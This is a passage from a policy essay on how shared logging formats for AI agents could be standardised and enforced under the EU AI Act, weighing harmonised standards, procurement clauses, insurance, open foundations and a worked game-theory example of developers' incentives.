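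The Act's biggest gap for this purpose is that it excludes research and testing done before a system goes on the market. US agencies have addressed such testing directly, but only with voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. These include collecting, retaining and analysing evidence; notifying the government; and sharing information publicly.

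### What a harmonised standard gives a company

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a law. The Commission doesn't write it, but reviews the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that products that comply with a cited standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

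Suppose a company sells a high-risk hiring agent. Without a harmonised standard, the company has to decide which events are "relevant" under Article 12 and defend that decision if a regulator questions it. If a standard exists and the company can show that it followed each clause, it is presumed to comply, and a regulator who objects has to show why following the standard wasn't enough. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that an annex to the standard lists for each clause. Companies may comply in another way, but they don't get the presumption.

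Neither an ISO standard by itself nor an EU code of practice gives a company this presumption of conformity. Even with the presumption, a company's logs may be unreadable to outsiders. As the drafts stand, a company could probably follow Article 12, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 and still produce logs that no other company's tools can interpret.

The timetable is also tight. The AI Act standards were due in August 2025, as Smith notes, and slipped to 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the last quarter of 2026 and assigned a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. Standards can now skip the final vote if the earlier consultation goes well. If they do, comments from the consultation have to wait for the next version. prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval in late September. iTeh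 Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That listing predates the final draft, but if it is correct, companies will have less than six months before the first duties apply.

### Who pays and who gains

| Group | Main cost | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Changing harnesses, storing more data, and keeping evidence of their own mistakes | Easier sales and fewer arguments with regulators |
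| Tool vendors | Losing customers who stayed because switching was hard | One format to support instead of one per harness |
| Customers | Slightly higher prices | Freedom to switch, and evidence when an agent causes damage |
| Insurers | Learning to interpret the records | A better idea of who caused a loss |
| Auditors | Adapting their tools once | Searches they can reuse at every company |
| Regulators | Writing tests and hiring people to read the results | Evidence they can compare between companies |

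An invented example shows why developers might all keep their own formats even when a shared one would be better overall.

Developers A and B sell competing coding agents. A large buyer splits its orders equally between them, earning each $3 million a year. Supporting a shared log format costs a developer $3 million a year. If both support it, each saves $2 million through cheaper tools and easier sales. If only one does, it saves nothing, because nobody builds tools for a format that only one developer supports. The table gives the yearly profits of A and B, in millions of dollars.

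| Formats in use | No rule | Buyer requires the shared format | No rule, but a free converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their own | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Only A switches | 0 and 3 | 3 and 0 | 2.5 and 3 |
| Both switch | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

Without a rule, A earns more with its own format whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If the buyer requires the shared format, a developer that doesn't switch earns nothing, so both switch. Each is then $1 million worse off, so both have a reason to lobby against the rule even though they would comply with it. The rule is still worth having if everyone else, including customers and auditors, gains more than $2 million from it in total.

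The last column assumes that a free converter cuts the cost of switching to $0.5 million. Both developers would be better off if both switched, but neither wants to go first. The buyer could solve this with a small bonus for the first to switch. A real converter would save less if the harness also had to start recording new information.

### Which levers would work

**Procurement** is the quickest way to give developers a reason to comply, because a government or large company can add a clause to its next contract without waiting for a law. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. A stronger clause would require the supplier to hand over a session's records within, say, two days, in a form that passes a named checking tool. But if every buyer writes its own list of fields, suppliers will face incompatible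 demands, so buyers should agree on a shared profile first. Procurement also has no direct effect on agents that developers never sell.

**The presumption of conformity** gives companies with high-risk systems a strong incentive to follow the European standard, because they face legal uncertainty if they don't. But the incentive covers only what the standard requires. If the standard doesn't specify a format, companies will get the presumption with private formats, and their lawyers will have no reason to ask for a shared one.

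The AI Office, the EU's AI regulator, may have more influence on the format than the standard. For the systems it supervises directly, it can order companies to keep data and provide access, and it can appoint outside auditors. It can fine a company that supplies incomplete information, and penalties for ignoring an order can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Companies therefore have an interest in keeping session records readable, since they might have to explain thousands of sessions to outsiders at short notice.

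**Voluntary agreements** are the only one of these levers that directly covers unreleased models. METR and the other embedded assessors could ask for records in a common profile as a condition of access. The US agencies could name a profile in a later edition of their key practices. A company can refuse or withdraw, but it would have trouble explaining why it alone refused.

**Insurance** looks promising but is the most speculative option. Insurers already ask companies about basic security measures before selling them cover against hacking, and could also ask about agent logs. But agents are too new for insurers to have enough past claims to know whether good logs reduce losses. Good logs might increase payouts by proving that the insured company was at fault. Large developers may also be able to bear many losses themselves, which would give insurers less influence over the companies with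 the most capable agents than over small firms.

**Free converters** are worth funding regardless, because they make every other compliance measure easier to use. They can't supply a missing field, so they work best alongside a contract or agreement that requires that field.

### The case against standardising early

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a good agent record looks like. Agent Skills became an open standard only in December 2025, so a format written in summer 2025 would have had no place for them. Researchers still disagree about what basic information to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. If a standard required only the items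 logged today, developers could treat them as the most they ever had to record.

This is a good reason to keep the required list short and give it a version number, but not to drop the list. The time of an action and the identity of the model will still matter in five years, whatever agents look like. Requiring a clumsy format is also a smaller mistake than requiring none, because an auditor can convert the format later, but nobody can recover an event that no system recorded.

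Early standards can also favour the companies that help write them. *Making digital regulation work* warned in 2025 that European companies could fall behind without balanced standards and inclusive processes. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and committee work takes time that small companies can't easily spare. An EU-backed programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 standards experts, an average of less than €8,000 each. Open-source foundations let anyone take part for free, but most engineers who can spend their working week on a specification work for large employers.

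The reply is only partly convincing. Many small companies use someone else's harness, so they would get a new log format with an ordinary update. Private formats also favour large companies, because they make it harder for customers to leave. But a small company that builds its own harness would have to do much the same engineering work as OpenAI with far fewer people. A regulator could give such companies more time, and any group that writes a standard should provide free code along with the text.

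The last objection is that companies will produce records that nobody reads, as happened with the supplier field in software bills of materials. It would help to make a field compulsory only after a named group of readers has used it to answer a real question. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could immediately justify requiring a timestamp on every action, but nobody has yet made as good a case for recording how long an approver had a page open.

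### A division of work

No single body combines speed, free access, legal force and independence from developers, so it makes sense to divide the work among several. The strongest alternative is to put everything through ISO/IEC and JTC 21.

| Task | Divided between several bodies | Everything through ISO/IEC and JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which information to require | Outside assessors, for example through the AI Evaluator Forum, after consulting developers | National standards bodies |
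| Define the trajectory profile, skill digests and change records | Agentic AI Foundation, with a published mapping to OpenTelemetry's names | A compulsory schema in ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Define signatures and receipts | An IETF working group | References to IETF standards |
| Write test sessions and a checking tool | NIST, with OWASP contributing cases in which an agent or attacker tampers with the log | Each country's testing laboratories |
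| Give the result legal effect | JTC 21 accepts the profile as one way to comply | Built in from the start |

The alternative has two advantages. Companies would have one text to follow, with no gaps between seven organisations that each assume another is handling a problem. They would also have less influence over the rules that apply to them. Several of the engineers who maintain Agent Skills work for AI developers, so they would otherwise be deciding what evidence their own employers have to keep. That is why the first row assigns the list of required information to assessors, even though developers know best how a harness works. People who have had to investigate without the right fields know best which ones are missing.

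Even so, dividing the work seems better. ISO/IEC 24970 took nearly two and a half years to reach its final draft without settling on a schema. Agents change faster than that, so a schema that needed an international vote for every correction would soon be out of date. The European route would also leave out tests of unreleased models, where the most serious incidents so far have happened.

A specification developed at an open foundation can still gain formal status later. ISO and IEC have a procedure for adopting specifications finished by an approved outside organisation, and the SBOM format SPDX became an international standard that way in 2021. EU law also lets the Commission approve technical specifications from bodies such as the IETF for use in public contracts. JTC 21 plans to start on the next version of its accelerated standards as soon as the current ones are published, so a profile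 that several developers had tested could be ready in time for the committee to consider.
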